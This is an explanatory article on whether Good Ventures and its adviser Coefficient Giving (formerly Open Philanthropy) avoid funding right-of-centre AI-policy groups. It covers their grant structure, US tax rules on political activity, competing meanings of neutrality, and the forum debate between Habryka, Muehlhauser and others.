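# Effective altruist funding of conservative policy groups and the dispute over political neutrality in AI-policy grants

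## The funders, the rules on political giving, and what neutrality could mean

Much of the philanthropic money for artificial intelligence (AI) policy work in the United States comes from a married couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, pays for the grants, while a separate organisation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), finds and recommends the grantees. The couple have also personally given large sums to Democratic campaigns, and AI policy needs support from officials of both parties, so people have long argued over whether the grants favour one side.

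Some critics in the effective altruist community say the funder avoids right-of-centre groups. These are organisations that call themselves conservative, libertarian or Republican-aligned, or whose leaders come mainly from those circles. The funder's staff answer that the work is nonpartisan and that good conservative proposals are scarce. Conservatives outside the community see the outreach to both parties as cover for a partisan network.

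Effective altruism is a movement that began in the late 2000s. Its members try to work out how to help others most with their money and time, and many give to global health, farm animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes, including those from AI. Open Philanthropy's founders and early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026), though the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, now thinks the movement's name has "a lot of baggage".

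### How a grant gets from the adviser to the donor

The division of labour between adviser and foundation was in place by 2015, when the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures jointly ran the Open Philanthropy Project. According to GiveWell's *The Open Philanthropy Project*, GiveWell staff did the research and Good Ventures decided whether to support what they found. The project became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures still has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's 2026 interview with Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* calls the adviser the foundation's "outsourced foundation staff".

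Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages for a typical grant. A staff member finds a possible grantee, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they like the idea, an investigation follows, which usually lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then writes up the full case, and a manager and senior leaders decide whether to recommend the grant. The proposal goes to an outside funding partner only after they recommend it, and the partner carries out legal checks and makes the formal decision. After payment, staff check on progress and consider whether to renew the grant.

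Good Ventures is one of several possible funding partners. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the bodies that award the grants it recommends: Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, which may lobby, and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity where an adviser suggests gifts and the charity makes the final decision. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* also mentions a private donor who picks AI safety grants one at a time from Coefficient Giving's suggestions.

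The phrase "Open Philanthropy funds X" can mislead because it doesn't distinguish between the staff who judged the work, the donor who agreed to it and the entity that sent the money. The organisation's own wording has added to the confusion. Toner explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that Open Philanthropy would write that it "made a grant" even though it had no final control over most of its grants. Later grant pages are more exact. In *SeedAI — General Support*, Open Philanthropy writes that it "recommended" $1,610,178 to SeedAI, an AI-policy group, in March 2025.

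The shorthand is more misleading when a grant is not made, because staff may have thought the proposal weak, or thought it strong but found the donor unwilling. Good Ventures had withdrawn from some areas of giving in 2024, and in October 2025 its adviser, Coefficient Giving, acknowledged that the two can also disagree about AI policy. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving gives conservative organisations as an example, since some of them could do valuable AI-policy work and still be a poor match for Good Ventures.

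Coefficient reports that over 99.5% of the grants its leaders conditionally approved were funded, and that most of the exceptions came at the grantee's request, so recorded refusals by the donor are rare. But this figure covers only grants that staff had already decided to recommend. An investigator who knows that the donor won't fund a certain kind of group has little reason to spend three months investigating one. The donor's preferences can therefore shape which grants are recommended without any refusal being recorded.

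The two organizations also share board members. Good Ventures' *Governance* page lists Tuna as chair of its board. She also chairs the board of Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs the grantmaking staff, and Moskovitz sits on both boards. Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of GiveWell, hold the other two seats on Coefficient Giving's board. Coefficient Giving's views are legally separate from the donors' and can differ from them, but the donors help govern the organization that advises them.

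Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It described the new name as part of a move to serve many donors, and it turned its programme areas into funds that others can pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors were already supplying a growing minority of the money, mostly for global health. Good Ventures remained the largest partner.

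### Why one funder's preferences matter so much

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running table of grantmakers, puts Coefficient's AI safety giving at about $400 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, came next with $60 million. Many of the table's figures are estimates, and they cover technical research as well as policy, but rough accounting can't explain so wide a gap. The gap may not close soon in absolute terms, because Coefficient's AI staff expected Good Ventures to make around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, according to their May recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

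Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, likens the situation to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Lewars argues that the number of other funders matters less than whether any of them could replace Coefficient as a group's main supporter, and that for many grantees none could. A programme officer's uncertain judgement can then decide whether an organisation survives. Lewars also describes strategy meetings in which people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is an anecdote from someone who runs a rival advisory business and declares the interest, but it points to an effect that cannot be seen in grant records, because a group that changes its plans to suit the funder does so before it applies.

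Lewars also takes seriously the case for keeping funding concentrated. If many funders can act alone, a harmful project can get funded even if only the most optimistic of them supports it. New grantmakers would also be less experienced and would compete for the same few senior staff. In response, Lewars proposes having a handful of large funders who share information.

A policy group's donors affect who will listen to it, a difficulty that a charity distributing malaria nets does not have. Coefficient itself argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from funders who are identifiably right-of-centre, and it says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a conservative think tank will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, for example, it can accept only as much from Good Ventures as it raises elsewhere,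 and without other donors it can accept nothing.

### What US law allows

Political neutrality has a narrower meaning in American tax law than in this dispute. In the Congressional Research Service report *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, Chung (2025) explains the rules for the kinds of organizations that fund or carry out policy work.

| Type of body | Lobbying on legislation | Election campaigns | Example |
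|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Allowed, if it is no "substantial part" of the charity's activities | Forbidden | Coefficient Giving Advisors |
| Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | Generally brings a 20% tax on the money spent; substantial lobbying can cost the foundation its exemption | Forbidden | Good Ventures Foundation |
| Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if it furthers the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as the primary activity | Coefficient Giving Action Fund |

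Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, whether by contacting legislators or by urging the public to do so. The definition generally excludes nonpartisan research and contact with executive agencies about matters other than legislation. A think tank can study how governments might test AI models, and can brief an agency on that agency's existing powers, without using any of its own lobbying allowance.

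Charities can choose a numerical limit on their lobbying, which starts at 20% of the first $500,000 they spend in a year and falls in steps to 5% of everything above $1.5 million, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity with a $2 million budget could spend $250,000 on lobbying without being taxed on it, of which at most $62,500 could go on appeals to the general public. Few charities choose this limit, and the rest are held to the vaguer "substantial part" standard, under which courts have accepted lobbying that took up between 5% and 20% of spending.

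Private foundations cannot choose the numerical limit. In addition to the 20% tax, a foundation owes a further 100% if it fails to correct the spending in time. This helps explain why Coefficient works with several funders. It says its network of funding partners lets it support projects involving lobbying.

The law is stricter on elections. The IRS guidance *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* describes an absolute ban on charities taking part in a campaign for or against any candidate. Charities may register voters or publish candidate guides only in a nonpartisan way, and a guide that has the effect of favouring a candidate breaks the rule.

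The ban applies only to candidates, however, so a charity may take sides on a policy issue that divides the parties. The US Tax Court set a limit in 1989, when it ruled that an organisation may not qualify as a charity if it serves the private interests of one party's members and bodies to more than a trivial degree. Within that limit, a foundation could fund only progressive think tanks and the tax authorities would still consider it nonpartisan. When a foundation calls itself a nonpartisan charity, it is describing its legal duties, and readers can infer little about the balance of its grants.

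The law also lets a charity's officers campaign as private individuals, provided the charity neither pays for it nor lends its name. Moskovitz and Tuna have done so through large donations. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog's online encyclopedia, reports that they promised $20 million to Democratic groups in 2016, making them the third-largest donor of that election cycle, and that Moskovitz gave $2 million to Senate Majority PAC in 2018. A foundation could not lawfully have made that 2018 gift, because Senate Majority PAC is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

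The dispute often mixes three kinds of money: foundation grants, the donors' personal political gifts, and spending by super PACs, which pool gifts from many people. InfluenceWatch covers the couple's campaign gifts and Open Philanthropy's grants in one profile labeled "left-of-center", although the same profile says that most of the grant recipients "tend to be politically non-partisan". Personal gifts are good evidence of what the donors want from elections, but weaker evidence about a grant to a university. Such a grant has to be judged by its recipient and purpose. These categories can overlap. InfluenceWatch lists Real Justice PAC both among Tuna's personal gifts and among the groups that Open Philanthropy supported. A charity may not give to a campaign committee, but a 501(c)(4) such as the Action Fund may, so Open Philanthropy's grants can occasionally be political money too.

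### Four meanings of neutrality

People who call this grantmaking neutral, or deny that it is, may have quite different tests in mind.

One meaning of neutrality is that the goal belongs to no party. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defined the goal as better odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its model was a bipartisan effort in 1991. Two foundations paid for a study of the Soviet Union's loose nuclear weapons, and after being briefed on it, the Democratic senator Sam Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar wrote the law that funded the weapons' dismantling. Hardly anyone in either party wants an AI catastrophe, so the goal easily meets this standard. The means are harder to keep neutral, because parties divide over regulation, and Open Philanthropy said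 in the same post that it was unsure whether tighter regulation would lower the risk or raise it.

Neutrality can also be procedural, with every proposal held to the same bar. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) comes close to this when Berger praises an approach in which any opportunity that clears the cost-effectiveness bar deserves funding. For malaria nets, staff can estimate cost-effectiveness in lives saved per dollar. For catastrophic risks, Coefficient says that formal calculation helps less and that it relies more on qualitative comparison, which leaves much to staff judgement. Toner wrote that in the early years senior staff had to support at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking, while up to 10% could go ahead on the officer's judgement with only basic checks. Toner also wrote that one mark of an attractive grantee was being competent "and/or aligned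 with our values". Staff could apply that standard evenly and still favour people who resemble them.

A portfolio test measures whether grants are balanced across political camps, regardless of how the funder chose them. It needs a baseline, which is debatable. The baseline could be equal sums for left and right, shares that match the parties' seats in Congress, or shares that match the applications received. The test also needs a rule for classifying grantees. A technology institute that calls itself nonpartisan but whose leaders all come from Republican offices is right-of-centre by one reasonable definition and not by another. Coefficient's published process includes no target for political balance.

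The last kind of neutrality is neutrality of effect, under which no party should gain from the grants. The tax agency applies a limited version of this standard when it considers a voter guide's effect as well as the intent behind it. The effect of policy research is much harder to trace and depends on events outside the funder's control, such as which party holds the relevant committee or whose candidate adopts the idea.

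A grant programme can be neutral in one sense and not in another. A hypothetical fund offers $10 million, in grants of $400,000, for studies of how government should test AI models for dangerous abilities. It receives 80 proposals from left-of-centre groups and 20 from right-of-centre ones. Reviewers score them without seeing the names, and a quarter of each camp's proposals score high enough to be funded, so the fund's advisers recommend 20 grants to left-of-centre groups and 5 to right-of-centre ones. The aim and the procedure are both neutral. The portfolio matches the applications exactly, but at four to one it falls far short of equal shares. If the fund reserved half the money for each camp, it would have to reject left-of-centre studies that scored high enough and fund right-of-centre ones that did not, so the procedure would no longer be neutral. The political effect is uncertain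 in either case, because a party would gain if its presidential candidate won votes by campaigning on the testing plan, whoever wrote the studies.

A donor who can decline recommendations might reject three of the five right-of-centre grants because of those groups' views on other subjects. The donor would then fund 22 of the 25 recommendations, or 88%, and the programme's procedure would not be even-handed, although the advisers' was. If the same proposals arrive the next year, advisers who have learned the donor's preferences may leave those three out and recommend only the other 22, all of which the donor funds. The approval rate rises to 100%, but the right-of-centre groups still have two grants.

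## The community critics: a funder that avoids the right pushes AI policy to the left

Oliver Habryka believes that Good Ventures behaves much like the hypothetical donor who turns down right-of-centre grants. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, an online forum where the rationalist community discusses reasoning and AI. That community overlaps with effective altruism and included many of the earliest writers on AI risk.

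In the second half of 2024, a LessWrong user complained that people could not trust Open Philanthropy on AI safety. Habryka replied, before the US election that November, that the problems were "substantially broader", and gave the funder's attitude to the political right as an example. Good Ventures had announced in June that it would stop funding some kinds of work. People have argued over Habryka's comment ever since. Dickens (2024) cited it in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* to explain a rule of thumb against giving to anything Open Philanthropy had funded, and was 80% confident that the funder had bad judgement on AI policy.

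### Habryka's argument, link by link

Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy does not want to fund policy work that is "even slightly right of center". The critics say this is because Moskovitz is active in the Democratic Party and doesn't want to be associated with anything "right-coded", or likely to be taken as a sign of right-wing sympathies. They argue that policy groups that depend on the money therefore avoid engaging with people on the right for fear of losing all of it, and that the funding thus encourages the polarisation of AI policy.

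Habryka began by warning that he was speculating about public-relations decisions that people had reasons to disguise. He was "quite confident of the broad trends" but thought he was more likely than usual to be wrong. He had pieced together the claim about the right from things he had heard.

That makes the first link hard to check. When another user asked which right-leaning projects could not get money, Habryka said he knew of no public examples and was uneasy about naming groups he had heard about in private. Without the name of a group Open Philanthropy rejected, others cannot judge whether politics was the reason. A weaker version of the claim has better support because it comes from the funder's side. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, rejected the words "even slightly" but acknowledged that Good Ventures did not think it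 was the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy.

The second link is partly a guess about motive. Moskovitz's large gifts to Democrats are public, and Habryka cited $24 million in support of Joe Biden in 2020, but such gifts cannot show why a foundation declines a grant. David Mathers, replying to Tremlett's *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024), distinguished two possible motives. Good Ventures might turn down right-wing projects because it thinks their ideas are bad, which Mathers had no problem with. Or Moskovitz might avoid whatever looks bad to influential Democrats, even if he thinks the work is good, to keep his influence with them. Mathers suspected the second motive and called it "a lot dodgier".

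Habryka later put more weight on reputation in general. In the 2025 podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he told Timothy Telleen-Lawton and a co-host that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation as well as good. A listener objected that Moskovitz had rejected this account as too narrow, and quoted him listing other limits: "energy, attention, stress, political influence". The last item gives Habryka's reading some support, but a donor short of energy and attention might turn away a controversial group from the left or the right.

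Another LessWrong user offered the Horizon Institute for Public Service as a counter-example to the third link. Horizon, which Open Philanthropy supports, places technology-policy fellows in government, including in the offices of both Democrats and Republicans in Congress. A funder determined to keep its grantees away from the right would be unlikely to pay for that. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy did fund explicitly bipartisan work, and that many of its staff would love to support more groups on the right but could not because of Moskovitz. But he thought Horizon's funding would have "a decent chance of being jeopardized" if an alumnus became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the programme, while a similar success on the left would not endanger it.

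This answer weakens Habryka's original claim considerably. He had first written that a group might lose everything merely for wanting to engage with the right. In the clarified version, engagement is acceptable, but a group is at risk if it belongs to the right or becomes known for helping it. His evidence that the left and right still differ in this respect is a prediction about something that had not happened.

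Habryka had some evidence that a group could lose all its funding over an association, but it concerned other subjects. He wrote that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him that groups working in certain areas at all were mostly ineligible for funding, even for their other projects. He named Lightcone, two summer programmes for students (SPARC and ESPR) and some Czech rationalist and AI safety groups. None of these is a conservative policy group, so he was extrapolating when he applied the rule to contact with Republicans.

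The fear could change behaviour even if it were mistaken. Suppose an institute gets $1.5 million of its $2 million budget from Good Ventures, and could raise another $300,000 by starting a programme for Republican offices. If its director sees a 20% chance that the programme would end the Good Ventures money, the expected loss is also $300,000, which cancels the gain. The lost money would be hard to replace if Habryka was right that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, a figure that Muehlhauser disputed. Habryka named no group that had held back for this reason, though such a group would have little reason to say so publicly.

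The last step in the argument has the least support. Habryka wrote that the incentive operated "with billions of dollars", far more than anyone was spending on AI policy. Elsewhere in the discussion he estimated spending on the whole field of AI safety, including technical research, at about $400 million a year. He offered no measure of how partisan AI policy had become, and the parties might divide over AI for reasons unrelated to philanthropy. Polarisation is also different from a general move to the left. If the funded groups talked only to Democrats, they might shape Democratic proposals while Republicans came to regard AI safety as their opponents' cause, and the law might not change at all.

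One safety researcher in the thread accepted Habryka's premise but defended the funder, arguing that more political influence was worth losing some AI safety grants. The researcher reasoned that the 2024 presidential election mattered greatly for AI and that most of the important technical work was now happening inside AI companies. Habryka replied that the funder would have "extremely little influence" on who won, and that its policy work had so far done harm. He also objected to the secrecy, because if a funder drops projects to keep its distance from one party and does not say so, other people will misunderstand why those projects have no money.

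### The staff-share test

A second critic in the thread, who posts as Akash, agreed that it was bad for Open Philanthropy to refuse right-coded work. Akash objected less than Habryka did to funders playing politics, and didn't much mind Open Philanthropy dropping parts of the rationalist community, but thought the funder played politics badly.

Akash wrote that even many of the "bipartisan" projects that Open Philanthropy funded were "quite left-coded". For any new initiative that calls itself bipartisan, Akash suggested asking what percentage of its staff is Republican. Akash called this only a heuristic, since a staff that is 90% Democratic can sometimes do real bipartisan work. In other cases, such a staff has few if any Republican contacts, knows Republican positions only superficially and has no real interest in Republican ideas.

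The test can indicate whether a group understands the people it is trying to persuade, which a list of meetings would not show. Horizon can place fellows with both parties whatever its own employees think, and that is enough to make it bipartisan in the ordinary sense. But Akash argues that employees' politics help predict whether a group has this understanding. A former Republican committee aide, for example, probably knows which arguments will fail in a Republican office before anyone drafts a memo.

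However, the test is a crude measure of bias in small organisations. If a quarter of the qualified candidates are Republicans and an institute hires ten people without regard to party, it has about a 24% chance of hiring one Republican or none. A low share of Republicans across many grantees would be stronger evidence of bias, but it could just as easily reflect who applies for such jobs as what the funder wants. Akash gave no figures for any grantee, so the claim that the bipartisan projects lean left remains one observer's impression.

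Akash also claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk directly to policymakers. Akash thought the funder would probably say that the messengers were too inexperienced and could do damage. Akash agreed that the choice was difficult, because few people had both policy experience and a good understanding of advanced AI, but thought the funder had repeatedly chosen badly. This first-hand account names no projects, and it concerns caution about blunt warnings more than any preference between the parties.

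Akash also thought the caution had not paid off, because Open Philanthropy still had a poor reputation among many policy people and journalists. Akash blamed this partly on unfair campaigns against anyone who worried about AI, and partly on the funder's own conduct, including its left-wing associations and how it played down the extent to which a single billionaire limited its choices. If Akash is right, the researcher's defence fails, because the funder gave up good projects and gained little influence in return.

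### A proposal for a right-leaning funder

Jackson Wagner, another participant in the thread, found the limits on Open Philanthropy understandable but frustrating, and thought they left room for a new, "more right-coded" funder with ties to effective altruism. With a billionaire's money, Wagner would fund a "completion portfolio" of work that Open Philanthropy could not support. It would include AI advocacy aimed at Republican politicians. Much of the rest would be unconventional science and technology, such as intelligence enhancement, reproductive technology, cryonics and gene drives to eradicate diseases, along with rationalist community-building.

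The fund would publish its reasoning and its grants, as Open Philanthropy did. Wagner contrasted this with the secrecy of the investor Peter Thiel, whose giving otherwise came closest to the idea. The fund's founder would have to accept that the press would always treat them as a villain. Wagner thought that even a donor with $10 million to $100 million could make a start, and that early success might attract larger donors. He noted that Moskovitz wanted more big funders in effective altruism but could hardly ask in public for a right-wing offshoot.

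A second funder would weaken the incentive that Habryka described, because a group that lost Good Ventures' support could apply elsewhere. But spread over five years, the sums come to only $2 million to $20 million a year for everything on Wagner's list, at most about a twentieth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety alone in 2025. Such a fund could start a few small policy groups but could not easily replace a large group's lost funding.

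The mix of causes is another difficulty. A conservative think tank that wants to brief Republican senators on AI would gain little from sharing a funder with cryonics and reproductive technology, which many religious conservatives dislike. Wagner grouped these projects because Open Philanthropy avoided them, which does not make them right-wing. Wagner also sketched a left-wing fund that might support wild animal welfare, research on digital minds and more aggressive AI activism, but expected less from it because Open Philanthropy had left more work unfunded to its right than to its left. Having one fund for each side might leave Democrats and Republicans with separate AI experts, whereas Habryka's complaint was that too few groups felt free to work with the right.

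### "This is false": the exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

The dispute moved to the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 November 2024, the day after the election. Tremlett had asked which organisations lost funding when Good Ventures withdrew from some areas. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market site Manifold, answered by reposting most of Habryka's comment. Chen and Habryka later recorded *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* together.

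Zachary Robinson replied the next day. He quoted Habryka's claim that the funder wanted nothing even slightly right of centre and added only "This is false." Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy for three years, more than half of them as chief of staff, and by then led the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Chen said he had assumed that Habryka was exaggerating somewhat, and asked for examples of right-of-centre policy work that Open Philanthropy had funded. On 8 November Max Nadeau offered one from Open Philanthropy's web page on foreign-aid policy. The page described an effort to build right-of-centre support for aid and gave the example of Civita, a Norwegian think tank that discusses development policy with the country's conservative lawmakers.

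Habryka rejected the example the same day. He said he had been writing about US politics and that "right of center" means something completely different in Norway. He had attributed the avoidance of right-of-center groups to a donor's concern for his reputation in a polarised United States, which would not prevent a grant to a Norwegian think tank. Nadeau's example refutes Habryka's sentence as written, because it covered "any policy work". But the example has no bearing on whether Good Ventures would fund a Republican-aligned AI group in Washington, which was the critics' real concern.

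Robinson's reply annoyed Habryka more. Habryka asked for evidence beyond Robinson's word, or at least some indication of whom Robinson had talked to. He said his own case rested partly on several people at or close to Open Philanthropy, who agreed that it was very hesitant about anything right-coded, and on "relatively concrete statements" by Moskovitz. He also cited the grant record, in which a language model he consulted found no right-of-centre US policy group. He did not quote the statements or name the people, so other readers had to take much of this on trust too.

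Habryka also drafted the answer he thought Robinson should have given. In it, Robinson would concede that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant about right-leaning groups and had a large left-leaning bias, but say that it would often overcome this for a good enough proposal. Habryka was "pretty sure" that Robinson believed something like this. This answer is much milder than Habryka's original claim, and Robinson's denial is consistent with it, because a funder can be reluctant to support right-of-centre groups and still support some. Robinson did not explain which part of the charge he was denying.

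By February 2026 he had still not elaborated. The AI researcher Richard Ngo then complained that six readers had marked the denial as "helpful" when it offered only reassurance from an authority figure. Chen, one of the six, said he had meant to thank Robinson for engaging and still wished somebody would give a fuller answer.

### Rationalist groups and conference speakers

When Chen reposted the comment, he added a different grievance. As he understood it, Moskovitz and the two organisations disliked the rationalist "brand" because it attracted right-coded people. He also said that Open Philanthropy had never funded Manifold, its sister charity Manifund or their forecasting conference, Manifest. He thought the projects had at first been too hard for a funder to make sense of, and speculated that Open Philanthropy later saw them as a risk to its reputation, partly because of the speakers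 at Manifest.

A funder's distaste for a conference's speakers is weak evidence about its attitude to conservative policy work. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, another commenter argued that the objection was to racist views in the rationalist community, such as "human biodiversity", a label for claims that races differ genetically in traits like intelligence. The commenter also cited earlier grants to the Niskanen Center, which grew out of the libertarian movement, and to part of the American Conservative Union. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had no lasting rule against the right. But the American Conservative Union grant dates from 2021, and Habryka places the change in Moskovitz's attitude in 2023 or 2024, so that grant cannot show what Good Ventures would accept afterwards.

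Habryka's list of organisations that could no longer get funding has the same problem. It includes Lightcone, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. He thought Open Philanthropy now avoided people who might say something strange or controversial, or who might come to oppose it, though he attributed one group's place on the list, that of the Alignment Research Center, to a conflict of interest. If he is right about the others, they are evidence of a cautious funder, but they have no obvious connection to the Republican Party. Habryka also has a personal stake in this part of the dispute, because Lightcone lost its funding.

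Most of the other replies to Tremlett concerned subjects outside party politics. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had lost support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. The Shrimp Welfare Project was losing a funder that had supplied 80% to 90% of its money. Leaf, which works with high-school students, was short of funds partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting community-building among minors. The lack of replies from conservative think tanks is only weak evidence that none had lost funding, because they would be unlikely to report it on an effective altruist forum.

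## The funders' defence: nonpartisan grants, few good proposals, and a donor's limits

Zachary Robinson gave no reasons for his denial. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, gave a much fuller defence on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2024. He wrote that he kept encountering misconceptions among rationalists and effective altruists about what his colleagues funded and why.

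Muehlhauser said that reducing catastrophic risks from AI through public policy was "not an inherently liberal or conservative goal", and that almost all the US work Open Philanthropy supported was nonpartisan or bipartisan and involved policymakers from both parties. But he said that most people in AI governance, whoever funded them, were personally left of centre and had mainly left-of-centre contacts. He concluded that AI policy work for conservative audiences was "especially urgent and neglected", and said that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre opportunities of this kind to several funders.

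Muehlhauser and Akash agree that the people in the field lean left. Akash saw this as a reason to doubt groups that call themselves bipartisan, while Muehlhauser saw it as a reason to pay for more conservative outreach. Muehlhauser treated the lean as a fact the funder had to work with, but he also wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's money in this area had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge. Its years of paying to bring people into the field gave it some influence over who they are.

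He also denied that Open Philanthropy was pushing its own policy programme. He wrote that its AI teams spent almost no time advocating specific policies and instead funded many people and groups to develop and debate ideas. These grantees sometimes backed nearly opposite policies, and hundreds of them disagreed with Open Philanthropy about basic premises, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe at all. This is good evidence that the funder tolerates dissent about AI, but weaker evidence of political range, since Democrats can disagree with each other about whether AI is dangerous.

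Muehlhauser said openly that he thought the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and needed "substantial regulatory guardrails". Many conservatives distrust regulation on principle. If a free-market institute proposed to study the harm done by AI rules, a grantmaker who thinks such rules are needed would probably not be impressed, and could reject the proposal without considering party at all. Muehlhauser could fairly answer that his job was to reduce the risk, and that a proposal unlikely to do so should fail no matter who sends it.

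Outsiders could more easily accept that answer if they could see how staff apply the bar. A critic on the same forum complained that AI safety funders judge most governance applications without formal criteria, and that nearly all their grantmaking experience comes from inside the effective altruist movement. If so, a reviewer might mistake an unfamiliar proposal for a weak one.

Muehlhauser warned against guessing why Open Philanthropy had turned down a grant. He said it declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often his colleagues thought the work was good but better suited to another funder. Some policy groups outside the United States, for example, did better with local donors, and other groups wanted money from someone with no past or present ties to particular AI companies. He said that Open Philanthropy advised more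 than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures on catastrophic risks. In the past year it had helped move tens of millions of their dollars, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. He also called Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders Open Philanthropy advised.

### The concession about Good Ventures

Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy recommended right-of-centre work to "several funders", but he did not say that Good Ventures was among them. A forum user who posts as Jason thought that Muehlhauser would have mentioned Good Ventures in such a well-written post if he could have, because the argument that prompted the post was largely about that funder.

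Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, but were far from Habryka's claim about anything "even slightly" right of centre. Another reader asked which kinds he meant, but he did not say. His wording leaves open whether Good Ventures objected to certain organisations, to the policies they wanted, or to advocacy as opposed to research.

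Habryka thought most readers of Muehlhauser's original post would have concluded that Good Ventures had no substantial preference against right-of-centre grants. He called this harmful and was glad that he and Jason had prodded Muehlhauser into clearing it up. The original post contained no false statement on the point, but it left out Good Ventures' preference, which was the fact that mattered most to the people Muehlhauser was answering.

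Muehlhauser did not think the concession should change anyone's plans much. His team had been looking for right-of-centre policy opportunities for years, and he said the main constraint was a shortage of projects that looked likely to reduce catastrophic AI risk. He said millions of dollars, "maybe tens of millions", were available for such projects, but only a few had met his team's standard. He told anyone who wanted to start or expand a group doing this work to apply.

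The claims that good conservative proposals were scarce and that Good Ventures had limits are separate, and both could be true. Those limits do little damage if other donors pay for every strong proposal that Good Ventures turns down. But Muehlhauser wrote that those donors declined most of what Open Philanthropy recommended, although its recommendations taken together often led to the groups getting money. He also wrote that his team had "consistently" found funding for work with the political right. These statements are compatible if the few conservative proposals that Open Philanthropy recommended were funded more often than its average recommendation.

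Habryka did not believe that money was plentiful. He thought Muehlhauser never met most of the people who could do good work on the political right, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He knew of one or two projects that eventually found funding, and his impression was that Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them. Muehlhauser, who counted being right of centre in a project's favour, guessed that his team had still thought those projects weak. Neither man named the projects, so readers cannot judge whether the team applied its standards fairly or failed to recognise good work.

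The two also disagreed about how much of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Habryka had estimated at least 95%. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team, and pointed to an example involving other donors. Habryka replied with a rough calculation. He thought other donors were putting about $20 million a year into that pool and credited Open Philanthropy with half of it, or $10 million, against about $600 million a year from Good Ventures. Roughly three such pools would bring the outside share to 5%.

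That calculation covers all causes, including malaria and farm animals. Habryka allowed that Good Ventures' share of AI governance funding could be "substantially lower" and said he knew much less about that area. So he did not refute Muehlhauser on AI governance, the subject that had started the argument, though Muehlhauser gave no figure of his own. Coefficient Giving has since said that it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice the previous year's amount, though most of the outside money had been going to global health.

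Muehlhauser also said Good Ventures could and did fund plenty of work that "engages with the right", such as Horizon's fellowships, and he expected it to fund more once Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. On this account, Good Ventures will pay someone to explain AI risk to a Republican senator's staff, but it may leave other donors to fund a conservative group that argues for AI safety in conservative terms. This does not address Akash's complaint that too few of the people doing this work understand Republican ideas the way Republicans do.

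### What Good Ventures announced in 2024

Muehlhauser did not give a date for Good Ventures' message about right-of-centre advocacy. The foundation's best-known withdrawal began in June 2024, when it announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not expand into new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. On Habryka's figure of $600 million a year, 5% would be $30 million.

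The foundation said that it had grown quickly, that each new cause took "significant time and energy" from its leaders, and that it now wanted to concentrate on strategies they believed in more strongly and had time for. It wrote that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also accepted that it was probably leaving significant opportunities to other donors.

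Alexander Berger shared the news on the forum, apologised to the grantees and said the field's reliance on one donor was a structural risk. Neither he nor Good Ventures published a full list of the areas being dropped, so commenters tried to compile one. They named work on wild animals, farmed shrimp and insects, and "digital minds", meaning AI systems that might have interests of their own. Neither announcement mentioned conservative AI policy.

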